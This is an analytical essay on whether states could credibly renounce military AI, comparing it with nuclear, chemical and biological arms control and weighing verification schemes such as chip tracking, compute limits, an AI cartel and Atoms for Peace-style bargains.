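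The Pentagon took about six months both to add ChatGPT to its portal and to replace Claude, which gives some idea of how quickly a state could break a promise to renounce military AI. A state starting from nothing would need longer because it would have no trained users or connected data.

Forgoing frontier AI altogether could mean not training such models or not using them. Most countries have never trained one, though they have made no promise not to. They lose some business and independence as a result, but they can rent or download other countries' models. A country that also refused to use the models would lose far more, because the refusal would affect every hospital, bank and software company. Other states could probably detect a large training run from its chips and electricity use, but not a downloaded model on a private server.

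So the promises that cost the economy least are mostly the hardest to verify, which was not the case with nuclear weapons.

### Civilian AI as latency

A country can run reactors without the enrichment or reprocessing plants that give it nuclear latency. In AI, the civilian sector itself provides the latency, because a state that kept AI out of its army would still have the models, chips, data centres and engineers.

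By a rough calculation, training a civilian model could do more than 99.99% of the computing needed for a military one. A civilian model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train might use 100 billion weights for each token. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of military text would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.005% as many. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do that in 25 minutes. By comparison, enriching uranium to reactor grade takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

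The model is further from being useful in a war than that figure suggests. Reinforcement learning on military tasks could take far more computing than simple fine-tuning. The armed forces would also have to collect and label secret data, acquire any drones the model would control, connect it to sensors and weapons, and learn where it fails.

But hardware can arrive quickly in wartime. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, reports that Russia and Ukraine each went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Both had wartime budgets and could buy parts from a large civilian drone industry, so a country at peace would probably move more slowly.

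Latency makes a promise to renounce military AI easier to give, because the state can change its mind if a threat appears, but it also makes the promise less reassuring to others. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states judging a verification scheme should compare the time needed to discover a violation with the time needed to "break out", meaning to gain a real military advantage from it, and ask whether anyone could stop the violator in between. The IAEA's one-month target for detecting a loss of highly enriched uranium may leave some time to respond before a bomb is ready. A defence ministry could adapt a planning model in a few months without visible signs, so its rivals might learn of it only after the model was in use. They would have more warning of a large fleet of autonomous drones, which needs factories, test flights and trained crews.

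A state that wants to reassure its neighbours can do little to reduce this latency in AI. The United Arab Emirates renounced uranium enrichment and still runs nuclear power reactors on imported fuel, but a country that gave up its capable models, chips and engineers would give up most of its civilian AI industry.

### The test of chemical and biological weapons

States have renounced chemical weapons while keeping civilian uses of the same chemicals, so shared technology does not make renunciation impossible. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and has been joined by 193 states, bans making, holding or using chemical weapons. Water companies still disinfect with chlorine, the first gas that armies used on a large scale in the First World War. Plastics manufacturers use phosgene, which killed more soldiers than chlorine did. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient in ballpoint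 ink, can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step.

The drafters avoided the problem by defining a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The definition also covers poisons that nobody has made yet. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, including the nerve agent VX. The company's software could be used to design drugs or poisons, but a state that made one of the new molecules to kill people would still break the convention.

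The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar test. It allows germs and toxins for protective and other peaceful purposes, so vaccine makers can grow dangerous microbes in the kind of equipment a weapons programme would need.

A state can therefore renounce, at least on paper, one use of a technology without physically separating it from the others. Dasdan lists the inseparability of civilian and military uses as one of the conditions that make AI harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This does little to distinguish AI from chemistry and biology, whose civilian industries also overlap heavily with weapons work. Dasdan's point that AI has no substitute is a stronger distinction.

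### Did states give up only what they did not need?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. States banned biological weapons, but these could harm their users, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts noted at the time that germ weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The ban also suited the great powers because it denied weaker countries a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

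Chemical weapons are harder to explain this way. Gas caused only about 1% of military deaths in the First World War, and armies later learned to protect themselves with masks and suits. But the United States and the Soviet Union still held about 70,000 tonnes between them near the end of the Cold War, so their generals evidently saw some use for it. By then both countries also had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate conventional ones, which could destroy most of the same targets without depending on the wind.

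This reasoning could be circular, because almost any weapon that states have given up can look unnecessary afterwards. The British assessment helps because it did not depend on knowing how the ban would turn out. Landmines provide another check. An anti-personnel mine has no civilian use, so if separability mattered most, it should be among the easiest weapons to renounce. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning these mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states then left the treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia and wanted mines to defend their borders.

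Military value therefore seems to explain which weapons governments ban better than separability does, though revulsion probably mattered too. Governments banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war in 1925, but did not ban possession of biological weapons until 1972 or of chemical weapons until 1993. Revulsion may itself have reduced the weapons' military value by discouraging armies from relying on them in their plans.

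Whether a state is likely to renounce military AI depends on which uses it would have to give up. General models have very broad military value because they help with intelligence, planning, logistics, software and much else. An army that gave them up would have no obvious replacement except thousands more staff. Giving up a narrower use may be easier. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. The ban covered one use of a very general technology, and the armies that accepted it lost little.

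### How verification fared

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members declare their stocks and the plants that handle chemicals of concern, and inspectors check them. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared, and inspectors verified the destruction. Inspectors have also made thousands of visits to ordinary chemical plants. Industry representatives helped negotiate the rules and pressed for limits that would protect trade secrets.

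The inspectors have been less successful with weapons that states do not declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers used Novichok, a Russian nerve agent, against a former Russian spy in England. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July Britain sanctioned seven scientists and two laboratories over that agent and a chemical believed to have killed the opposition activist Alexei Navalny in 2024. Russia denies involvement in both cases. Any member may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but no member did so in the convention's first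 25 years.

These violations are serious, but they involve far smaller quantities than the old arsenals. Inspectors could verify that those arsenals were gone because a shell full of nerve agent is a distinct physical object, even though its ingredients may come from an ordinary factory.

Inspectors have much less to count with biological weapons, since a laboratory can grow a large batch from a small sample. Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention has no independent inspection body. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that its signatories did not believe verification was possible but signed anyway because cheating would not critically threaten their security.

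The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but violated it by expanding its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. The treaty's members later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose secrets of its biodefence work and its companies.

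Military software, like biological weapons, is easier to hide than chemical weapons, because a state can easily copy a model and conceal it. The consequences of cheating could be much worse than with biological weapons. A nuclear-armed great power could tolerate the risk that a rival was secretly growing anthrax, but it would find it much harder to ignore the risk that a rival had a secret lead in military planning or cyber operations.

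### What governments have promised so far

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, shows that lawmakers can separate civilian and military AI by use. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a company sells the same system to an army and a hospital, the hospital's version has to comply, and a military system falls under the act once somebody uses it for policing or disaster relief. But this is nearly the opposite of renouncing military AI, because the act puts strict rules on civilian uses and lets each member state decide what its armed forces may do. The EU's treaties leave national security to its members.

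In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states agreed to use military AI lawfully, test it, train the people who operate it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, provides for no inspections and does not call on any state to give up a weapon. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left this out.

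The United States and China took up that point a year later, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest limit on military AI that the two leading AI powers have accepted together, but it is narrow. It does not cover using AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, either of which could shape the decision a human makes in a few minutes. Neither country can check what the other has connected to its command system.

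Dumbacher finds the same informality in the history of information technology. Governance of the internet and the radio spectrum relies on expert reports, technical standards and confidence-building measures, while aviation, chemical weapons and nuclear fission have treaties. Dumbacher expects governance of more advanced AI to resemble that of the internet and radio, because AI's use is hard to observe. Autonomous weapons should be easier to regulate because they are physical objects, but Dumbacher's table lists only the Political Declaration for them.

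Governments tried to go further in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference of the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is a detailed account by a supporter of binding rules. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to do it in one year. But every decision needed consensus, so the majority kept making concessions to win over Russia and the United States.

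By about 2 a.m. on the Saturday, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an "instrument" that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead and no longer included the prohibitions. The delegates agreed to work on the instrument for two years but did not settle whether it would be binding. Any one of them can block the result.

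Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, was more positive. He told AFP that the process should establish which weapons international humanitarian law already allows states to forbid and which they can only regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). That would at least produce definitions, which any later promise will need. But the talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons, so even a strict treaty might not apply to a language model that helps staff plan strikes for a human to approve.

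### Who could afford to give it up?

Great powers have the least reason to renounce military AI, because they have no stronger state to protect them. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first did, and the United States and China are competing to be first in AI. Their other examples suggest that great powers accept limits mainly on weapons they do not expect to need. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew thirty years later, once the technology looked more promising.

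Great powers can also accept limits when more of a weapon stops being useful. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, another thousand warheads added little, and they could agree on reductions. Nobody knows whether additional military AI capability will also stop being useful at some point. If each new model gives its owner a further military advantage, neither side will want to stop developing them.

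An ally of the United States could rely on American AI, just as Japan and West Germany relied on American nuclear protection. It could, for example, receive intelligence that American models have analysed. But the United States can stop sharing suddenly, as it did in March 2025, when it suspended intelligence support to Ukraine for about a week. An ally also needs soldiers who can operate alongside American ones, and its own defences against drones.

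The United States pressed the allies it protects to forgo nuclear weapons because each new nuclear state reduced its control and increased the risk of war. It has no similar reason to keep AI out of allied armies. The outside pressure that did so much to limit nuclear weapons is now mostly pushing allies towards military AI. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, and Meta opened its Llama models to several allied governments the same year.

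States that rent foreign models might seem best placed to renounce military AI and keep civilian AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest giving countries access to advanced AI through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the supplier's computers. The customer gets the civilian benefits without holding the model's weights. The supplier can see the requests, refuse military ones and cut off a customer who breaks the rules, so it has much more control than Anthropic had over Claude on the Pentagon's networks.

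Few governments would be comfortable for long with renting civilian AI from a foreign supplier under strict conditions. They would be sending their companies' and hospitals' data to the supplier, and a quarrel with its government could interrupt services across the economy. Unlike buyers of reactor fuel, they can instead download an open model that is some months behind the best and run it themselves. An army could do the same, so a state that rents its civilian AI may still have a capable model on a military server.

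Small states also disagree about whether to ban autonomous weapons. Many that supported binding rules in Geneva have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up, and a ban would protect them from countries that have them. But a small state with a dangerous neighbour may see cheap autonomous drones as its best chance of holding off a larger army, much as Finland and the Baltic states came to see landmines.

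## Could there be an Atoms for Peace bargain for AI?

Under the nuclear bargain, most states gained access to reactors and fuel, promised not to build the bomb and let inspectors check. Several writers have proposed similar deals for AI, usually with advanced chips or access to frontier models as the reward. Most of these deals would impose safety rules or limit who can build the most capable models, but few would require anyone to give up military AI.

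| Proposal | What members get | What they give up | How others would check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips for Peace | Chips, model access, aid | The freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated | Inspections, peer review, intelligence |
| Inspection agency with a chip treaty | Advanced chips | The same | The agency certifies each country's regulation |
| Non-proliferation club | For outsiders, use of the club's models | For outsiders, building frontier AI themselves | Tracking chips across borders |
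| International monopoly | A share in one joint project | All national frontier projects | Control of the chip supply |
| AI cartel | Military AI technology, access to markets | The freedom to disguise military systems | Markers and audits |
| Limits on behaviour | The same restraint from rivals | Particular acts | Watching what states do |

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes an agreement modeled on Eisenhower's speech and led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would make three commitments. Each member would regulate frontier AI at home, to standards aimed only at catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. And members would together keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous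 models away from outsiders who might undercut the first two commitments.

A central organisation would set the standards, and members would write them into their own laws. The organisation's experts could carry out inspections, and members would review one another, as governments already do for rules against money laundering. A country that failed to comply could lose access to chips and software.

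A member could still supply a frontier model to its own army, provided the model met the safety standards. O'Keefe expects the plan to work best if private companies continue to do most of the development, because governments may be less willing to regulate their own projects. The rules would therefore cover the commercial model an army starts with, but perhaps not the army's modified version.

The shared benefits could include cash, training, cheap access to models, or computing capacity reserved for running them. O'Keefe warns that a country might take chips or weights and then leave the agreement. Chips give a supplier less leverage than reactor fuel does, because a power station needs new fuel every year or two, while a chip keeps working for years after the supplier stops selling. But a supplier can immediately cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers.

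The United States briefly planned something like the chip part of this bargain. Its AI Diffusion Rule, since abandoned, would have let governments in a large middle group of countries double their chip quota by aligning their export controls and technology security with American policy (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). O'Keefe also concedes that the bargain would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside.

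### An agency, a club or a monopoly

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an inspection agency to certify that countries regulate frontier AI properly, and a treaty under which countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Inspecting regulators is less intrusive than inspecting models, but certification would provide little information about what a country's army does.

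An agency that inspected the leading powers' models would also have to go further than the IAEA has. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the IAEA's intrusive monitoring applies largely to regional powers. The United States, Russia and China never let it police their weapons programmes.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the most feasible option is a non-proliferation club, in which a few powers would keep frontier AI to themselves, agree on rules for using it and share some of the economic benefits with everyone else. Tracking chips across borders is easier than monitoring what happens inside a country, and powerful states like rules that preserve their lead. Club members would also give up very little. The club would work only if outsiders could enjoy the benefits without holding the technology, and if companies eager to sell to them did not weaken the rules. Export controls have loosened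 before, when the strict Western system known as CoCom gave way to the Wassenaar Arrangement after the Cold War.

The United States and China would also have to want the same bargain. In a work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They find no comparable understanding about AI.

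The most drastic option is an international monopoly, which Emery-Xu and colleagues adapt from the Acheson-Lilienthal report. A single international body would control the supply of advanced chips and run all the largest training projects. No state would have enough chips for a national training run, so nobody would have to ask whether one was civilian. To reassure the major powers, the body could require several governments to approve each run with a digital key, or put its data centres where any of those powers could destroy them.

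But whoever gained control of the body would control the best AI in the world. The 1946 plan failed even though only one country had the bomb and no private industry depended on it. Today, governments would also have to take frontier development away from companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it too early to choose between the monopoly and the other options.

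### A cartel that labels military AI

Of these schemes, only the AI cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose in the volume by Kreps and colleagues is designed to separate military from civilian AI. Members would keep their military systems but label them, so they could no longer hide them among civilian products. They could refuse to share military AI with countries that did not adopt the standards, much as nuclear suppliers demand safeguards.

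Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and could buy only from certified suppliers. Companies might also fear being left out. American chemical companies, for example, faced possible losses of $600 million a year if they were shut out of the markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

These incentives explain why a company would label what it sells to an army, but not why a government would label a system it wants to hide. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if secret cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage. A marker would also identify only the Pentagon's own copy of ChatGPT. An officer could do much of the same work with an unmarked copy, because the two share weights.

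### A worked example: 50,000 chips for civilian use

Suppose a country receives 50,000 H100 chips, about the quota the Diffusion Rule set for most countries, for a national data centre and promises to use them only for civilian purposes. If each chip runs at 40% of its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the centre performs about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day.

Inspectors could count the chips and match their serial numbers, which would make it hard to resell the chips secretly. They could also read the electricity meter. The centre would draw roughly 70 megawatts at full load, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole centre for 58 days, so inspectors could probably detect it.

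Military use could require far less computing. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens of military text takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 30 seconds of the centre's time. Running the model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. If 1,000 staff officers each used a million tokens a day for planning, they would need 2 × 10²⁰ operations a day. The centre could supply that with 23 of its 50,000 chips, even if they ran at only 10% of their top speed.

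More accurate meters would not solve this. A 1% error at a large reprocessing plant can hide enough plutonium for ten bombs, while a 1% error in the data centre's annual total would hide about 10,000 of these fine-tuning runs.

To learn what the chips were doing, inspectors would have to look further inside, and each step would expose more.

| What inspectors examine | What they could see | What would stay hidden | Secrets exposed |
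| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and serial numbers | Whether any chips have left | What the chips compute | The size of the centre |
| Electricity and network records | Large training runs, busy and quiet periods | The purpose of any job, and most small jobs | Training schedules, customer demand |
| Customer accounts | Whether the army or a known contractor rents chips | Front companies, and civilian customers who pass on results | Customer lists and prices |
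| Code, weights and training data | Fine-tuning on military material | Copies running on other chips | Training methods, the model itself, perhaps medical records |
| Requests and answers | Open requests for military help | Requests that could be civilian | Most of what customers do with the model |

Even inspectors who saw how a model was being used might not be able to tell whether the purpose was civilian or military. A plan for moving 400 trucks along damaged roads could be for flood relief or for an army brigade. Hospitals and software firms would also be reluctant to open their records if the inspectors came from a country with competing companies. Checks built into chips might confirm the size of a computing job without exposing the data, but they could not show what somebody later did with the result.

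Renting out a model on the supplier's own computers would be a much stronger check, but it would give a foreign company constant access to the contents of the last row, which inspectors would see only occasionally.

So inspectors could check a promise not to train very large models fairly well, but not a promise of civilian use.

### Horowitz and Kahn's objection

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the nuclear comparison has led people to expect too much control over the spread of AI. In their view, the non-proliferation system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can obtain. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition, but chips meet it only partly and temporarily, because smugglers move them, Chinese companies can learn to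 make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. If open models are good enough for most business and military work, states have less reason to want the restricted chips.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a country either has the bomb or does not, and that even an old, simple bomb changes its position in the world. The value of AI increases gradually with performance. This makes it harder to say when a state has broken a promise, but it also makes small violations less dangerous, so an AI agreement could tolerate some cheating that a nuclear agreement could not. That would change if a future system gave its owner a decisive and lasting lead, which Horowitz and Kahn consider possible but unproven.

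They would prefer governments to work through existing organisations and standards. Their examples include the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's civil aviation agency and the American regulator of food and medicines. These bodies know far more about medicines, aircraft and radio than a new AI agency would, and they could start sooner.

But two of the three examples largely leave out the armed forces. The 1944 convention that created the aviation organisation applies only to civil aircraft, and members of the telecommunication union keep their "entire freedom" over military radio equipment. Horowitz and Kahn note that policies already cover weapons testing, but those policies are mostly national. Their approach is a sensible way to govern civilian AI, but it would leave military AI mainly to each government and the laws of war.

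### Controlling all frontier development

Defenders of the nuclear comparison reply that chips can at least be counted, and that an agreement could cover every large training run, whoever it was for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop runs above an agreed size. Governments would keep a global register of chips, sellers would check buyers' identities, and some chips might eventually need a renewable licence to keep working. Such licences would make chips more like reactor fuel, because a supplier could cut off a buyer by refusing to renew.

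If a whole class of computing were banned, inspectors would not have to tell civilian runs from military ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that such a ban is easier to check than rules that separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The Acheson-Lilienthal board reached a similar conclusion about nuclear work.

Limiting all frontier development answers the objection about detection, but it changes the bargain. Atoms for Peace let civilians keep using the technology, whereas this limit would also stop hospitals and companies from getting better models. That is a deliberate trade-off, since the proposal is meant to prevent a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI. One of its authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

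The limit would also have to start low and fall as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals to set it at 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a group of chips. The 50,000-chip data centre's top speed is only half the proposed limit for a group of chips, but it could perform 10²⁵ operations in six days. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what the centre did over time as well as count its chips. Armies could also keep using models trained before the limit took effect, including those anyone can download.

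### Promises about behaviour

States can also promise not to use the technology in certain ways, rather than restrict the technology itself. Each side benefits from the other's restraint, and inspectors may not need to enter a laboratory or data centre. But other states must be able to detect violations, and some are much easier to detect than others.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give several reasons why the great powers could accept the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Space is open to observation, the treaty restricts deployment but not research, and nuclear weapons in orbit offered little military advantage. The last reason makes the treaty a weak precedent for limits on militarily useful AI.

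The 2015 Obama–Xi pledge against commercial cyber theft covered an activity that was more useful and harder to detect. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the pledge. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the pledge. It may have helped for a while, though a military reorganisation in China and American indictments are also plausible causes of the decline.

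The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 may be a better precedent. The American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships or manoeuvre dangerously near them, and their officers met every year to discuss complaints. It did not limit the number or type of ships, and each captain could see how the other side behaved.

Governments could write similar rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, such as a minimum distance from another country's forces. Observers could check the distance without knowing whether a person or a program was steering, but they could not tell from outside whether a human had approved a target. Promises of human control, including the one the United States and China made about nuclear weapons in 2024, therefore rest largely on trust.

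### Where governments stand

At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Its main elements include common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that need it (allAfrica, 2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

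The summit produced an offer and a set of possible obligations, as in Chips for Peace, but it did not make the offer conditional on the obligations. Countries also would not promise to use the shared chips only for civilian purposes.

Guterres dealt with military AI mainly through limits on behaviour. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that the line between civilian and military uses of technology was blurring. He again asked for negotiations on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons, and said that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

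Interest in AI at the UN has grown quickly. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. But the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that July, was not meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. Secretary-General Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, has said that the ability to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a few companies.

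Neither of the two leading AI powers has offered such a bargain. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump gathered leading executives in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. China's draft export controls would restrict some advanced AI but exempt open models.

President Emmanuel Macron of France has suggested making market access the reward. He told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. He said companies should have to accept its principles before selling their products. The Next Web reported that neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories on 9 November.

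Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to set conditions too. She said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". Suppliers attached conditions under Atoms for Peace because they feared what their customers might do. Mottley, whose country has fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier AI company, is asking for protection from the supplier.
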